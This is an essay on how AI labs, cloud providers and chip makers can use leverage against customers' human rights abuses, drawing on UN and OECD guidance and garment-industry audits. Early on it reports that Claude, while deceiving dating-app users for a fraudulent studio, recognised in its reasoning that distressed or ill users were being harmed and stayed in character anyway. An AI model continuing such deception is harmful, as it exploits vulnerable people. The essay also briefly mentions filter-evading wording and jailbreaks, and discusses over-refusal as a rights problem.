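# How AI developers and cloud providers use leverage over customers and compute suppliers

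## What leverage means and who supplies whom in AI

In the human rights standards for business, leverage is a company's ability to change the harmful conduct of another organisation it deals with. In April 2026, a China-based app studio was using Claude, the American company Anthropic's AI model, to play most of the people on a network of more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that more than 4,700 invented personas talked with at least 25,000 people over two weeks, and that these people did not know they were talking to Claude.

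Anthropic banned the accounts. But the studio had bought its access through resellers that rotate accounts, used other companies' models for photos and suggested replies, and ran its servers on Google Cloud. Several companies therefore had some leverage over the studio, but each saw only part of what it was doing. How much each company could have changed depends on how much of the studio's activity it could see and stop.

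### Leverage in the UN Guiding Principles

The definition of leverage comes from the commentary to Principle 19 of the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011), which describes it as a company's ability "to effect change in the wrongful practices" of whoever is causing a harm. A UN interpretive guide, *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), extends the definition to parties that contribute to a harm.

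On this definition, a right to cancel a contract is leverage only if cancelling, or the prospect of it, changes what the other side does. A customer who can immediately buy the same service from a rival may not change anything in response. A company that has too little leverage can try to get more, for instance by offering the other party training or incentives, or by acting together with others.

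The duty to use leverage rests on three further principles. Under Principle 11, companies should avoid infringing human rights and should address the adverse impacts they are involved in, meaning harm that removes or reduces a person's ability to enjoy a human right. Principle 13 extends this to harm linked to a company only through its business relationships, even if the company did not contribute to it. How much a company is expected to do depends on whether it causes the harm, contributes to it or is only linked to it. The UN counts both suppliers and those who receive a company's products as part of its value chain, so a lab has to look at its customers as well as its vendors.

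Principle 17 covers due diligence, the continuing process of finding, addressing, tracking and reporting such harms. The UN says this should start early, because the terms of a contract can already raise or lower the risk. It also allows a company with too many relationships to examine them all to start where the risk of harm is most significant, as any lab that sells access to a model over the internet will need to do.

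None of this is binding law, and that was deliberate. Ruggie (2011), in *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, recounts that an earlier UN draft would have given companies the same range of duties directly under international law that states accept by treaty. Business groups and human rights groups fought over the draft, few governments supported it, and the Commission on Human Rights declined to act on it. The UN then appointed Ruggie to start afresh, and he spelled out what existing standards imply without creating new obligations. The Human Rights Council endorsed the result unanimously in June 2011, as Shift, a non-profit that works on the Principles, notes in its online edition.

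A company does not break international law merely by leaving its leverage unused, and national law decides whether it is liable for anything. But the Principles are an agreed standard that governments, investors and campaigners can use to judge a company's conduct. The UN also treats the responsibility as existing over and above national law, so a lab cannot meet it by pointing out that its customer acted legally under local law.

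### From the chip to the person holding the phone

Seven kinds of party stand between the factory and the person using an AI product. Contracts and encryption can narrow what each of them sees, but the usual position is roughly this:

| Party | What it sells | What it can see afterwards | What it can still switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Processors | Little, unless buyers agree to tracking | Future shipments and support |
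| Data centre operator | Space, power and often the machines, on a lease | Power use, network volume, who enters the building | Power and connections |
| Cloud provider | Computing and storage, by use | Who holds the account, what they pay for and how much they use | The account and everything running on it |
| Lab | Access to a model, or a licence to run a copy | Prompts and answers, if it keeps them | Accounts, but not a copy running elsewhere |
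| Reseller | Access it has bought from a lab | Its own customers and often their exchanges | Those customers' access |
| Deployer | A product or service with a model inside | Its users, their conversations and their payments | The feature, or a user's account |
| End user | Nothing | The screen | Their own use |

The chip maker's position is changing fastest. Udinmwen (2026), in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, reports that Nvidia now requires cloud operators outside the United States to run software that verifies where its chips are, and that it will send inspectors to their sites. This is meant to keep chips out of countries under export restrictions. Whether it can work at scale has been disputed. The US Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require tracking by inspection, company attestation or a signal from the chip. The industry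 association to which Nvidia belongs called those mandates potentially infeasible. Yet according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an interview in MIT Technology Review, Nvidia's representatives told a sponsor of the bill that the company could do it, though never in writing. Even perfect tracking would only establish where a chip is, not what it is used for.

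Data centre operators' leverage is much harder to target. Constantin (2026) reports in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* that the rocket company SpaceX rents its Colossus 1 site to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, having struggled to link the site to its other data centres. An operator on that scale could in principle shut down the lab's machines, cutting off every customer who depends on them, but would find it hard to cut off just one app studio.

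A cloud provider can target a customer more precisely. The dating studio's backend ran on Google Cloud, so closing that account would have disrupted the studio whichever model it was using. In this respect, Google arguably had more leverage than Anthropic. But it is hard for a cloud provider to know when to use this leverage, because from the outside a fraudulent chat app's servers look much like an honest one's.

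The conversations passed through the lab's model, but this helped the lab detect the fraud less than one might expect. Claude produced roughly 2.36 million messages for the studio in two weeks, under instructions that read like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app. Anthropic says that neither the deception nor the charging for messages was visible in any single exchange. In a few sampled cases, including some in which users disclosed serious illness or acute distress, Claude's reasoning identified the harm, but the model stayed in character anyway. The fraud depended on the difference between what the studio told its users and what it told the model. A lab that sees only what the model was told has to find other signs, such as patterns across accounts. When others run an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, the developer can't see the instructions or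 conversations and can't cut off access.

Resellers also make it harder for a lab to know who its customers are. The lab sees only the reseller's accounts, which in the studio's case were largely throwaways, and may ban them without learning who was behind them. In response, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, require prior approval for any service that gives third parties direct access to its models, but not for apps that use a model to power their features. This should help with resellers who want to keep doing business with OpenAI, but it probably won't do much about those who already use false identities. Cloud platforms that resell a lab's model are more respectable intermediaries, but what the lab knows about their customers still depends on what the platform agrees to share.

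That leaves the deployer, an organisation that uses a model in its own product or operations. The deployer knows the most about what is going on, but in this case it was the wrongdoer. The studio's system tracked which users had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot. The studio hired real people to take video calls and mixed them into the feed, about one for every three AI personas, so that the apps would pass a sceptical user's checks. It also built in a control that switched on only while Apple or Google was reviewing the apps for their stores. Users could stop paying, but they had no way to tell the real profiles from the fake ones.

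### Companies that hold several places at once

Some companies hold more than one position in this chain. SpaceX is a lab, a compute supplier and a deployer. It bought the AI developer xAI in February 2026, so it now makes the Grok models. It makes more than half its money by renting computing power to competitors, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026). It also owns the social network X and, since this year, Cursor, a tool for programmers that has offered other labs' models. Google develops its own models and rents computing power from SpaceX. In the dating case, it was also the studio's cloud provider and ran one of the two app stores reviewing the studio's products.

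This matters for leverage because a company's hold over another in one area can be offset by its dependence on that company in a different area. It also means that when one of these companies cuts off another, outsiders will often find it hard to tell whether the reason was safety or competition.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, allows for such overlaps in its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, published on 19 February 2026. It sorts companies by activity into three groups and expects some to fall into more than one:

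- Group 1 supplies the inputs: data, code, capital, chips, computing power and cloud services. App stores belong here too.
- Group 2 designs, builds, tests, deploys and operates AI systems.
- Group 3 uses AI systems in its own operations, products and services, as a bank or a manufacturer might.

The OECD and the EU's AI Act use "deploy" differently. For the OECD, deploying a system means making it available for use, which is a Group 2 activity. Under the AI Act, a "deployer" is anyone who uses the system under their own authority, which is closer to Group 3. A company that builds a dating app on a rented model is probably in both groups.

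Like the UN Guiding Principles, the guidance is voluntary. According to *The OECD’s new responsible AI guidance* (Abelson and Bijelic, 2026), all the OECD's member countries, 17 partner governments and the EU support it. The groups that had lobbied for it were less enthusiastic. The OECD deliberately took what it calls a "risk-agnostic" approach so that the text would not become outdated. In *‘Risk-agnostic’ approach of new OECD AI guidance a missed opportunity for workers*, the trade unions' advisory committee to the OECD (TUAC) objected that without concrete risks and remedies, the guidance is little more than a collection of widely available information. Petterson is less critical in *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, arguing that no other government-backed framework covers the whole chain.

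OECD Watch, which represents civil society groups at the OECD, shares the unions' complaint and adds that the guidance neglects governments as users of AI, and as possible misusers of it under repressive regimes. This second criticism bears directly on leverage and seems right. Group 3 covers enterprises, so it leaves out police forces and ministries of defence, although they may well be the customers with the greatest power to do harm. This gap in the OECD's text does not excuse suppliers, however. The United Nations expressly includes state entities among the business relationships that Principle 13 covers, so a lab owes the same attention when it sells to a ministry as when it sells to a bank.

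### Three directions of pressure

Pressure can travel along this chain in at least three directions, and they work quite differently.

A lab can put pressure on a deployer by ending its access to models. On 28 August 2026, OpenAI told SpaceX that it would wind down the contract supplying its models to Cursor, and proposed 12 November as the last day. The contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms, citing earlier breaches by Elon Musk's companies and its own greater accountability for how customers use its coming model. SpaceX is also a rival, so the case is not a clean example of using leverage to protect human rights. It does show how a lab can combine a clause written in advance, a deadline, and the withholding of future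 models in the meantime. OpenAI acknowledged that the people most affected would be the developers who use Cursor.

A cloud provider or other compute supplier can put pressure on the lab or any other customer. The best-documented example concerns price. 凤凰网's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that the contract between SpaceX and Anthropic lets either side leave on 90 days' notice, and that SpaceX has similar exit clauses with Google and the AI company Reflection AI. According to the report, the investor Chamath Palihapitiya has argued that if data centre capacity becomes scarce, SpaceX could cancel, then offer the same machines back at two or three times the price, and Anthropic would have almost no choice but to accept. A supplier able to force a higher price in this way could presumably also make the lab promise to treat its own customers in a certain way.

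A lab can also use its position as a buyer to put pressure on its compute supplier. Musk replied to Palihapitiya that the clause could hurt SpaceX too, because its income would fall if computing power became plentiful and cheap. Anthropic is SpaceX's largest customer, so its threat to leave should carry weight. But *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), which compares the two companies' filings, finds that neither company can give notice under the amended terms until January 2027 on one agreement and March on the other. Those terms are worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. After those dates, Anthropic's leverage will depend largely on whether anyone else has that much computing power to rent.

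## Deciding what a company owes

Under the UN Guiding Principles, whether a company owes anything, and how much, depends first on how it is involved in the harm, not on how much leverage it has. Leverage matters later, when the company works out what it can usefully do. OHCHR, the UN human rights office, treats involvement and leverage as separate questions because a supplier with no leverage over a customer may still be involved in what the customer does.

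### Cause, contribute or directly linked

If a company's activities, products and business relationships have nothing to do with a harm, the company owes nothing under the Principles, however powerful it is.

If the company has some connection to the harm, the next step is to ask whether its own actions or omissions were enough to produce the harm. If so, the company caused it. The United Nations gives the example of a restaurant that routinely discriminates against customers by race. In the OECD's AI example, a developer trains a model on its users' private data and fails to stop the model from leaking that data.

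Often the harm also required somebody else to act. In that case the company contributed if it made the harm more likely, either by giving the other party a reason to cause it or by making it easier to cause. A buyer that changes an order at the last minute, without moving the deadline or the price, contributes when its supplier breaks labour standards to deliver on time. The OECD adds that a contribution has to be substantial. The UN Principles contain no such threshold, but OHCHR reaches much the same conclusion, since a trivial influence on a client doesn't make the harm more likely.

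The last category is direct linkage, where the company neither caused the harm nor contributed to it, but a business relationship connects the harm to its products, services or operations. The UN's example is medical scanners that clinics use to identify female foetuses so that parents can abort them. OHCHR requires a link between the product and the harm itself, so having the wrongdoer as a customer isn't enough. For example, a lab that sells a coding assistant to a mining company is not directly linked to the mine's pollution of a river. But the link can pass through several companies, which matters for cloud providers and chip makers.

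The same product can put its maker in different categories, depending on the customer and the intended use. The OECD imagines a company selling a system that reads workers' messages, watches them on camera and flags the discontented ones. A buyer with a record of unlawful union busting uses it to identify and dismiss organisers. The seller contributed to the harm because the product's intended use was likely to cause harm, it had too few safeguards, and the buyer's record made things worse. In a second case, a university obtains the system to study productivity but secretly uses it to monitor its own staff. The OECD says the seller did not substantially facilitate this harm, since neither the stated purpose nor the customer gave cause for alarm. This seems a little generous, as the same missing safeguards presumably made the university's misuse possible too.

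BSR's *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Risk Mitigation* (2025), a consultancy's guide for people working on generative AI, turns the test into a flowchart. One step is to decide whether a product adds to the conditions that make a harm possible. Read literally, this step would make every lab a contributor to every misuse of its models, because every capable model adds to those conditions. Yet BSR classes the developer of a well-protected chatbot as only linked to the harm when bad actors "jailbreak" the chatbot (get around its safeguards) and use it for disinformation.

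OHCHR's advice explains how both can be right. Supplying an ordinary service does not in itself facilitate harm, but it does when the supplier knew or should have known of a risk and did nothing to make the customer reduce it. For a general-purpose product, then, the test depends mostly on what the supplier knew, what it could have found out, and how it responded.

### What each answer requires

The official commentary on the Principles, which Shift's *Pillar 2* carries in full, attaches different duties to each kind of involvement:

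| Involvement | What the company should do | Remedy for the victims |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Stop the harm or prevent it | Provide it, or cooperate in providing it |
| Contribute | End its own part, then use its leverage to reduce what remains as far as possible | Provide or cooperate in its share |
| Directly linked | Use its leverage, or build some; failing that, consider ending the relationship | None owed, though it may choose to help |

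A linked company has the most to weigh in deciding how to respond: how much leverage it has, how much it relies on the relationship, how severe the abuse is, and whether ending the relationship would itself hurt people.

Remedy can mean an apology, compensation, restoring what the victim lost, or a guarantee that the harm won't happen again. When several companies contributed, OHCHR would have each answer for its own share, but it offers no formula for calculating the shares. The company closest to the harm has the primary responsibility. A bank that contributed should press its client to pay, for instance by withholding further funds, and should provide its own share of the remedy even if the client refuses. It does not necessarily have to cover the others' shares, because that would reward them for refusing.

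Under Principle 22, companies should provide remedy where they "identify that they have caused or contributed" to a harm. A company that denies having contributed should cooperate in good faith with any legitimate process for settling the complaint, but OHCHR does not expect it to provide a remedy until a court or another binding process obliges it to. This is a weakness, because a company that can plausibly call itself "linked" has a financial reason to do so. In 2017 a group of banks tried to claim that label for almost everything their clients did.

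### How linkage becomes contribution

In a discussion paper that January, the Thun Group, whose members included Barclays, Deutsche Bank and UBS, argued that banks would generally cause or contribute to harm only through their own activities, such as how they treat their employees. On this view, any harm a borrower did with a loan was at most linked to the bank, and the bank would never owe the victims a remedy.

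Ruggie (2017), in *Comments on Thun Group of Banks Discussion Paper*, replied that the Principles gave no basis for this. He wrote that contribution and linkage lie on a continuum, and that where a case falls depends on how far the company enabled or encouraged the harm, whether it knew or should have known about it, and how good its efforts to reduce the harm were. For example, he argued that a bank that makes a general loan to a private prison company accused of severe abuses, without a very thorough investigation and strict conditions, is contributing to whatever abuse follows, even if no part of the loan pays for a particular prison. He also noticed that the hypothetical banks in the Thun Group paper's case studies asked questions, applied pressure and turned down deals, as if they believed they could be contributors.

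The Thun Group's paper led BankTrack, a campaign group, to ask OHCHR for advice (BankTrack 2017). OHCHR replied in June and agreed with Ruggie. In one of its examples, a bank finances an infrastructure project with a clear risk of forcing people from their homes. If the bank knew or should have known of the risk and took no steps to get its client to deal with it, the bank has arguably contributed to the evictions. In another example, a bank is one of several lenders to a client that breaks health and safety rules, against agreed standards and its own policies. This bank has not contributed, but once someone tells it about the violations, it should use whatever leverage it has.

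OHCHR lists some reasonable steps for a bank whose client is causing harm, such as raising the matter with the client's board, persuading other lenders to join in, or making further finance depend on a correction. A bank that takes none of these steps over time could "eventually be seen to be facilitating" the harm, and so be contributing to it, even if it makes no new loan.

Ignorance is only a limited defence, since the test covers what a company should have known. A bank that looked properly and still missed something has not necessarily fallen short, but one that avoided looking probably has. OHCHR also judges a company by what it did or failed to do rather than by the outcome, so a bank that tries seriously to stop an abuse and fails is in principle still only linked to it. OHCHR reasons that judging by outcome would make banks contributors to every harm connected with their money, however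 careful they were.

The advice is not binding and sets no deadline, and the word "eventually" allows long delays. *Steps forward and steps back on the road to access to remedy* reports that the banks held to their position at a meeting of the group that June.

The OECD has since applied the idea to AI. In its example, a company developing a tool to detect skin cancer buys labelled images from a contractor whose workers suffer psychological harm from viewing them. At first, the company is linked to the harm. If it keeps buying and does nothing, it may come to contribute to the harm.

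The argument may be stronger for a lab than for a bank. A bank may have paid out the whole loan before it learns of the abuse, and after that it can only apply pressure. A lab that serves a model from its own computers supplies it again with every request. After a credible warning, the lab produces each further harmful answer while on notice, so there seems to be little reason to give it as long as a bank to decide what to do. Releasing an open-weight model is more like making a loan, because the developer can't take back the copies that people have already downloaded, though it can still decide what to release next.

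### Whether power alone creates a duty

The duties to act described so far all depend on a company having some involvement in the harm. Some people have wanted to base the duty on the company's power instead. *The Case for Leverage-Based Corporate Human Rights Responsibility* (Wood, 2012) traces this idea to the UN Global Compact, a set of voluntary principles from 2000 that asked companies to support human rights within their "sphere of influence". Ruggie was the Compact's main drafter, but by 2008 he had rejected the phrase as a way to define what companies owe.

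He objected that "influence" conflated the harm that a company's own activities and relationships cause with the leverage it has over somebody else who is doing harm. Making companies responsible wherever they have leverage assumes that "can implies ought", and it would make some companies responsible for harm they had no part in.

Ruggie also thought that such a rule would invite manipulation. A large, profitable company in a small, poor country could soon be doing the government's job without having been elected, and the government would have less reason to build up its own services. Anyone who wanted to avoid dealing with a problem could leave it to whichever company was rich enough to fix it.

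Wood accepts that power isn't enough. A prosperous Canadian company with no business in Cambodia, he says, has no duty to help Cambodian children merely because it could. But he thinks that leverage can be one source of a duty, and his model is rescue. A passer-by who can pull a drowning child from a pond at little cost should do so, despite having done nothing to put the child there. Since that duty falls on any stranger who happens to be nearby, it has to be limited to emergencies. A company that already has some relationship with the victim or the wrongdoer is not a stranger, so Wood argues that its duty can extend to less desperate cases. He sets four conditions:

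- **A morally significant connection.** This can come from a relationship with the victim or the wrongdoer, or from the fact that the harm concerns the company's own products or activities.
- **Ability to make a difference.** An appreciable improvement is enough, and it counts if the company could achieve it only together with others.
- **Acceptable cost.** The cost should be modest, though a closer connection justifies a higher one.
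- **Serious harm.** There must be a substantial threat to a human right, but not necessarily to life or liberty.

The resulting duty is to make a reasonable effort, and it grows or shrinks with each condition.

Wood distinguishes four types of responsibility, according to whether a duty comes from a company's impact or its leverage, and whether it is negative (avoid harm) or positive (do good). A lab meets an impact-based negative responsibility when it keeps its model from leaking personal data, and a leverage-based negative one when it presses a customer to stop a harmful use. An impact-based positive responsibility might be to build tools that help disabled people take part in public life, and a leverage-based positive one might be to persuade customers to build such tools. Wood defends all four types. On his reading, Ruggie's framework fully accepts only the impact-based negative type,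 leaves a little room for the leverage-based negative type, and rejects both positive types.

Principle 13(b) covers harms that a company is linked to but has not contributed to. Wood argues that without a contribution, the company's duty can only come from its ability to influence others. He concludes that the final Principles accept a modest version of the influence-based responsibility that Ruggie had rejected.

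He is right that something changed. Under the final Principles, the developer of the jailbroken chatbot can't learn about the disinformation campaign and do nothing, as it could if companies were responsible only for harms they had contributed to.

It is less clear that the duty comes from leverage. OHCHR advises that a company without leverage can still be involved, and under the commentary such a company should seek leverage. So the link seems to create the duty, and leverage seems to determine what the duty requires. In this respect, the Principles demand more than Wood, who makes ability a condition of having any duty. A lab could try to escape his version by keeping itself powerless, for example by storing no records of how customers use its model and leaving any right of suspension out of its contracts. Wood could answer that doing so is itself a culpable omission. The Principles reach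 a similar result more directly, because they take into account what the company should have known and whether it tried to gain leverage.

Ruggie's worry about manipulation is also more serious than Wood allows. Suppose a lab is the largest tenant of a data centre, and another tenant runs an abusive app on a rival lab's model. Nothing the lab makes or does is linked to the harm, so under the Principles it owes nothing. Under Wood's conditions it might owe something, because it has a relationship with the data centre's operator, the harm concerns its own industry, and a threat to leave could well work. Campaigners would then have good reason to target the lab, which has the most power, instead of the operator, which hosts the app. Wood would reply that a weak connection creates only a weak duty, but the lab would still have a duty, and nobody could tell it in advance how much it had to do.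 A link to the company's own products therefore seems a better test for a minimum standard that applies to every company.

Wood is more persuasive on harms that no single company can stop. He discusses customers in a bar who watch an assault that none of them could have prevented alone. Each should have tried to get the others to help stop it. The example fits AI well, because a lab, a cloud provider and an app store may each be able to do only part of what is needed, and each can use the others' inaction as an excuse.

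### Uses nobody foresaw, and uses nobody has banned

A lab might accept all of this for banks and still object that its own product is different. A bank knows roughly what a loan is for. A general-purpose model has no particular purpose, and the ability that lets it retouch a wedding photograph may also let it create a fake nude of a stranger. The model may have millions of users, and every possible abuse has probably been predicted by someone, so critics could always say afterwards that the lab "should have known". Every abuse would then count as contribution by the lab, and companies would in effect be responsible for outcomes, which OHCHR itself calls unreasonable.

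Like the UN, the OECD lets a supplier with too many customers to examine start with the most significant risks, and it asks the supplier to take reasonably foreseeable misuse into account. A lab therefore has to know which kinds of misuse are common and grave and prepare for them, but it doesn't have to predict what a particular customer will do. To judge how likely a misuse is, the OECD would look at evidence such as repeated reports of people misusing similar systems. The lab can't offset the harm with its model's many good uses, because under the commentary to the UN's Principle 11, which Shift also includes, doing good elsewhere does not make up for a failure to respect rights.

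The objection still holds for misuse that really is new. But it only means that the lab is classified as linked to the misuse rather than contributing to it, and that protection starts to weaken when the first credible report arrives.

Other critics doubt that companies should be doing this at all. They may ask what right a lab has to stop conduct that a legislature has considered and left legal. A handful of companies control the most capable models. When these companies refuse lawful customers, they are making rules that nobody voted for, and they apply them in countries where they answer to no one. The companies will make mistakes, and people who lose access may have nowhere to appeal. They also have commercial reasons to find a rival's conduct objectionable. Ruggie's own point about democratic legitimacy supports these critics.

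Part of the reply is that a company isn't punishing anyone when it stops supplying its own product, because the customer can still do whatever the law allows without the company's help. The standard is also supposed to be a published list of internationally recognised rights, not the company's private morality. Under the Principles, companies should respect these rights even where local law doesn't address them. Wood adds that a duty confined to a company's own relationships and products doesn't turn it into a government, and that the state still has its full duty to protect people.

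This reply has merit, but it is weaker when customers have few alternatives. If the only three suppliers of a service all refuse a customer, the effect is close to a ban. Refusing can also violate rights. BSR gives the example of a chatbot that won't explain why a racial slur is offensive because the question contains the slur. BSR suggests borrowing the questions that human rights courts ask about restrictions, including whether the aim is legitimate, whether the restriction is necessary, and whether a less intrusive one would achieve the same aim. A lab that can answer these questions about a specific customer and a severe harm has a fairly strong case for refusing, but one that cuts off a whole category of lawful speech because some of it is distasteful probably doesn't.

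### One app and four companies

Suppose an app lets people upload a photograph of someone they know and returns a sexual image of that person. Its maker told a lab that it was building a portrait editor, and found wording that gets past the lab's filters. The app runs on servers rented from a cloud provider, with processors from a chip maker that has never heard of the app. The lab forbids sexual images of real people, tests its filters, and makes reasonable checks on new customers. A woman then finds images of herself made by the app. She sends each company the app's name, a description of what it does, and enough evidence for them to check her report.

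| Company | Before the complaint | Afterwards, if it acts | Afterwards, if it does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| App maker | Causes the harm | Has caused it, and owes remedy | Goes on causing it |
| Lab | Directly linked | Directly linked | Soon contributes |
| Cloud provider | Directly linked | Directly linked | Contributes once it has had time to check |
| Chip maker | Directly linked at most | Directly linked at most | Probably still no more than linked |

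The app maker seems to cause the harm, because making the image is its own act and the whole point of the product. It might say that its users are the cause, since no image exists until somebody uploads a photograph, but the app maker still makes the image. If a user then sends the image round the woman's office, the user causes that further harm and the app maker contributes to it. Either way, the app maker has to stop and provide remedy. It had that duty before the complaint, which only removed any excuse for not acting.

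The lab is in the same position as BSR's chatbot developer, but only because of its safeguards. The OECD cites explicit images made for sexual harassment and blackmail as an example of a grave impact, so a lab that sells an image model can hardly claim to be surprised by them. If the lab had released the model without serious filters, or had adapted it for this customer without asking why a portrait editor needed nudity, it would have been contributing to the harm before anyone complained.

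When the complaint arrives, the lab can check it against the app's requests, if it keeps them. If the lab investigates promptly and blocks the images, it remains linked to the harm rather than a contributor to it, even if the app maker switches to another model the next day. If it ignores the complaint and keeps generating images, it quickly becomes a contributor, because it is making part of each new image itself.

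The cloud provider sold ordinary computing and had no particular reason to suspect this customer. It may be unable or unwilling to read what is on the servers, but it can read the app's public description and ask the customer to explain. This may take a little longer than the lab's check. The provider can't use the lab's involvement as a reason to wait, because if both companies do nothing, each expecting the other to act, both are moving towards contribution.

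The chip maker is the difficult case. The OECD counts hardware manufacturers among the companies that should carry out due diligence, and a link can run through several businesses, but a general-purpose processor is only remotely connected to any particular image. If the chip maker is linked, it should at least pass the complaint to the cloud provider and ask how it handles such cases. Wood's conditions would probably excuse it even from that if asking would make no appreciable difference. Ignoring one complaint about one app is unlikely to make the chip maker a contributor, because its silence has almost no effect on what happens. But if complaints kept arriving about the same cloud provider, which was known for sheltering such apps, and the chip maker went on to sell it more processors without asking anything, its conduct would start to resemble the loan to the private prison.

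Before the complaint, only the app maker and its users owe the woman a remedy. If the lab and the cloud provider ignore her complaint, each also owes a share for the harm that follows. If the app maker closes down, the remaining companies would not necessarily have to cover its share under OHCHR's advice, and they would owe her nothing if they had acted promptly. Unless national law gives her a claim against one of them, she could be left without compensation even though every company still in business had done what the Principles ask.

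## What other industries learned from using leverage

Even when a company clearly should use its leverage, doing so may not help anyone. Frontier labs have been pressing others to behave better for only a few years. Clothing brands, electronics companies and telecoms operators have done so for longer, and researchers have measured some of the results. In most of these cases a buyer pressed its suppliers, whereas labs and cloud providers mostly press their customers.

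### Factory audits before Rana Plaza

Clothing brands rarely own the factories that make their clothes. Starting in the 1990s, many brands responded to criticism of those factories with social audits. An auditing firm visits a factory, checks its wages, hours and safety against a code of conduct, and reports what it finds. The factory has a reason to comply because the brand could place its orders elsewhere. According to GBH's *Factory Audits and Safety Don't Always Go Hand in Hand* (2013), Walmart alone hired firms to carry out more than 9,800 inspections in 2011.

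On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Dhaka, Bangladesh, collapsed, killing 1,134 people and injuring around 1,800. According to *Oversight and accountability in the social auditing industry*, two of the garment factories inside had gone through the audit process of the Business Social Compliance Initiative (BSCI), a scheme that many European retailers shared. The German certification company TÜV Rheinland had audited one factory in the complex, Phantom Apparel, a few months earlier. *More for show than safety*, by the legal campaign group ECCHR, says the audit report described the building's construction quality as good.

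The auditors' usual defence is that nobody had asked them to check the structure. HuffPost's *Bangladesh Collapse Shows Safety Audit Shortcomings* reports that BSCI's managing director said its auditors were not building engineers and could not have found the problem. BTW Media reports evidence from a Canadian lawsuit over the disaster that the retailer Loblaw had paid for social audits but had not expressly commissioned the auditing firm to assess whether the building would stand up.

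This defence is partly fair, but it doesn't explain why the audits also seem to have missed problems within their scope. ECCHR says the Phantom Apparel report failed to note child labour, forced overtime and discrimination against women. ECCHR is not neutral about the auditor, but there are good reasons to expect such failures. A garment worker told HuffPost that factory owners decide what workers say to auditors and warn them not to complain. An investment analyst told GBH that companies were essentially paying the auditing firms to protect their brand. *Oversight and accountability* says penalties for poor audits were limited, so auditors risked little by missing problems that would be expensive for their clients.

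The survivors got little help from the courts or from complaint bodies. The Canadian courts dismissed the claims, partly because they found no duty of care. In 2016, survivors and human rights groups complained about TÜV Rheinland to the German contact point for the OECD's guidelines, and Human Rights Watch (2018) notes that the process took two years.

Better engineering might not have been enough, however. Cracks had appeared the day before the collapse, and an engineer had warned that the building was unsafe, but managers with orders to fill sent the workers back in. The workers could not afford to refuse, and no inspector with the power to close the building intervened. The brands had leverage over the factories but no arrangement for using it quickly when someone found a danger.

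### The Bangladesh Accord

In May 2013, clothing brands and trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a legally binding agreement for five years. It differed from the earlier audits in several ways:

1. Brands that were normally competitors shared one inspection programme, so a factory faced a single set of demands.
2. Engineers inspected structures, fire safety and electrical systems, and set each factory a list of repairs with deadlines.
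3. Inspectors returned to check the work. A factory that refused to do it received warnings, and eventually every signatory had to stop buying from it.
4. The brands were bound too. The unions could take a brand to arbitration for breaking its promises, which included agreeing commercial terms that made the repairs affordable.

The *Quarterly Aggregate Report* (2023) of the International Accord, the agreement's successor, for example, has a section on suppliers that failed to comply and an annex on structural defects serious enough to require temporarily evacuating a factory.

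Factories made repairs, but more slowly than the Accord had planned. The Daily Star's *82pc remediation complete* reported that about 1,600 factories had made 82% of the required repairs, but that only 127 had finished everything on their original lists. By January 2020 the total had reached 91%, according to the trade publication Just Style, but it had risen by only two percentage points in a year. The repairs left until last were probably the most expensive or disruptive.

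That year a national body, the RMG (ready-made garments) Sustainability Council, took over the inspections. Its *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026) covers 1,773 factories and 156,325 safety defects as of 30 June 2026. Inspectors had verified repairs to 81% of the defects, and the share rises to 88% if it includes repairs that factories say are ready for checking. These figures don't mean that factories have become more dangerous since 2020, because inspectors found more than 60,000 of the defects on return visits and the method of calculation has changed.

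The programme reported these figures itself, and they measure repairs rather than lives saved. They are still more reliable than most social audits, because a sprinkler system or a strengthened column is easier to verify than a factory's claim that nobody works forced overtime.

It is harder to say which part of the Accord got factories repaired. The Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, a parallel programme of mostly North American brands, had weaker obligations and no union signatories. It reported 93% of repairs complete after five years, according to Just Style's *Bangladesh Alliance releases final factory safety report*. If that figure is roughly right, binding the brands by law may have mattered less than the Accord's supporters think. In both programmes, many buyers acted together, engineers made repeat visits, and factories risked losing orders. The legal terms may still affect how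 long such an effort lasts, since the Alliance closed after its five years.

The threat of lost orders became less direct after the handover. The Daily Star reported that the RMG Sustainability Council, unlike the Accord, could not legally force brands to stop buying from factories that weren't making repairs. Brands that sign the successor agreement still accept obligations of their own, but a factory whose buyers haven't signed faces less risk of losing orders if it doesn't make repairs.

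Factories also needed money, and after four years the Accord launched direct financial support to help them finish, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh*. Starting earlier would have been better, because an owner who can't afford a fire door can't install one, even under threat.

### What Nike's audits could and couldn't do

The Accord concerned physical hazards. The best-known evidence on ordinary working conditions comes from Nike, which gave researchers access to its audit records. *Does monitoring improve labor standards?* (Locke, Qin and Brause, 2007) examines whether checking factories against a code of conduct improved conditions, using audits of more than 800 suppliers in 51 countries from 1998 to 2005.

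Nike spent considerably on monitoring, but monitoring alone had limited results. Conditions appeared to improve significantly when suppliers also got help with underlying causes such as poor scheduling, low quality and inefficiency. In Locke and colleagues' view, a factory that plans its work badly will fall behind and make its workers stay late, whatever its code of conduct says. An auditor can record the overtime, but the factory will keep needing it until somebody fixes the planning.

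This research measures success by audits, so any abuses that auditors miss will be missing from the data too. *Beyond corporate codes of conduct* (Locke, Kochan and colleagues, 2007) supplemented the audits with close study of individual factories. Two Mexican garment factories made similar products for Nike and got comparable audit scores, but the researchers found real differences in how the factories treated workers and traced these to how each organised its work. Another problem is that Nike did not choose at random which suppliers to help. Better-run factories may have been readier to accept help, which would make the help look more effective than it was.

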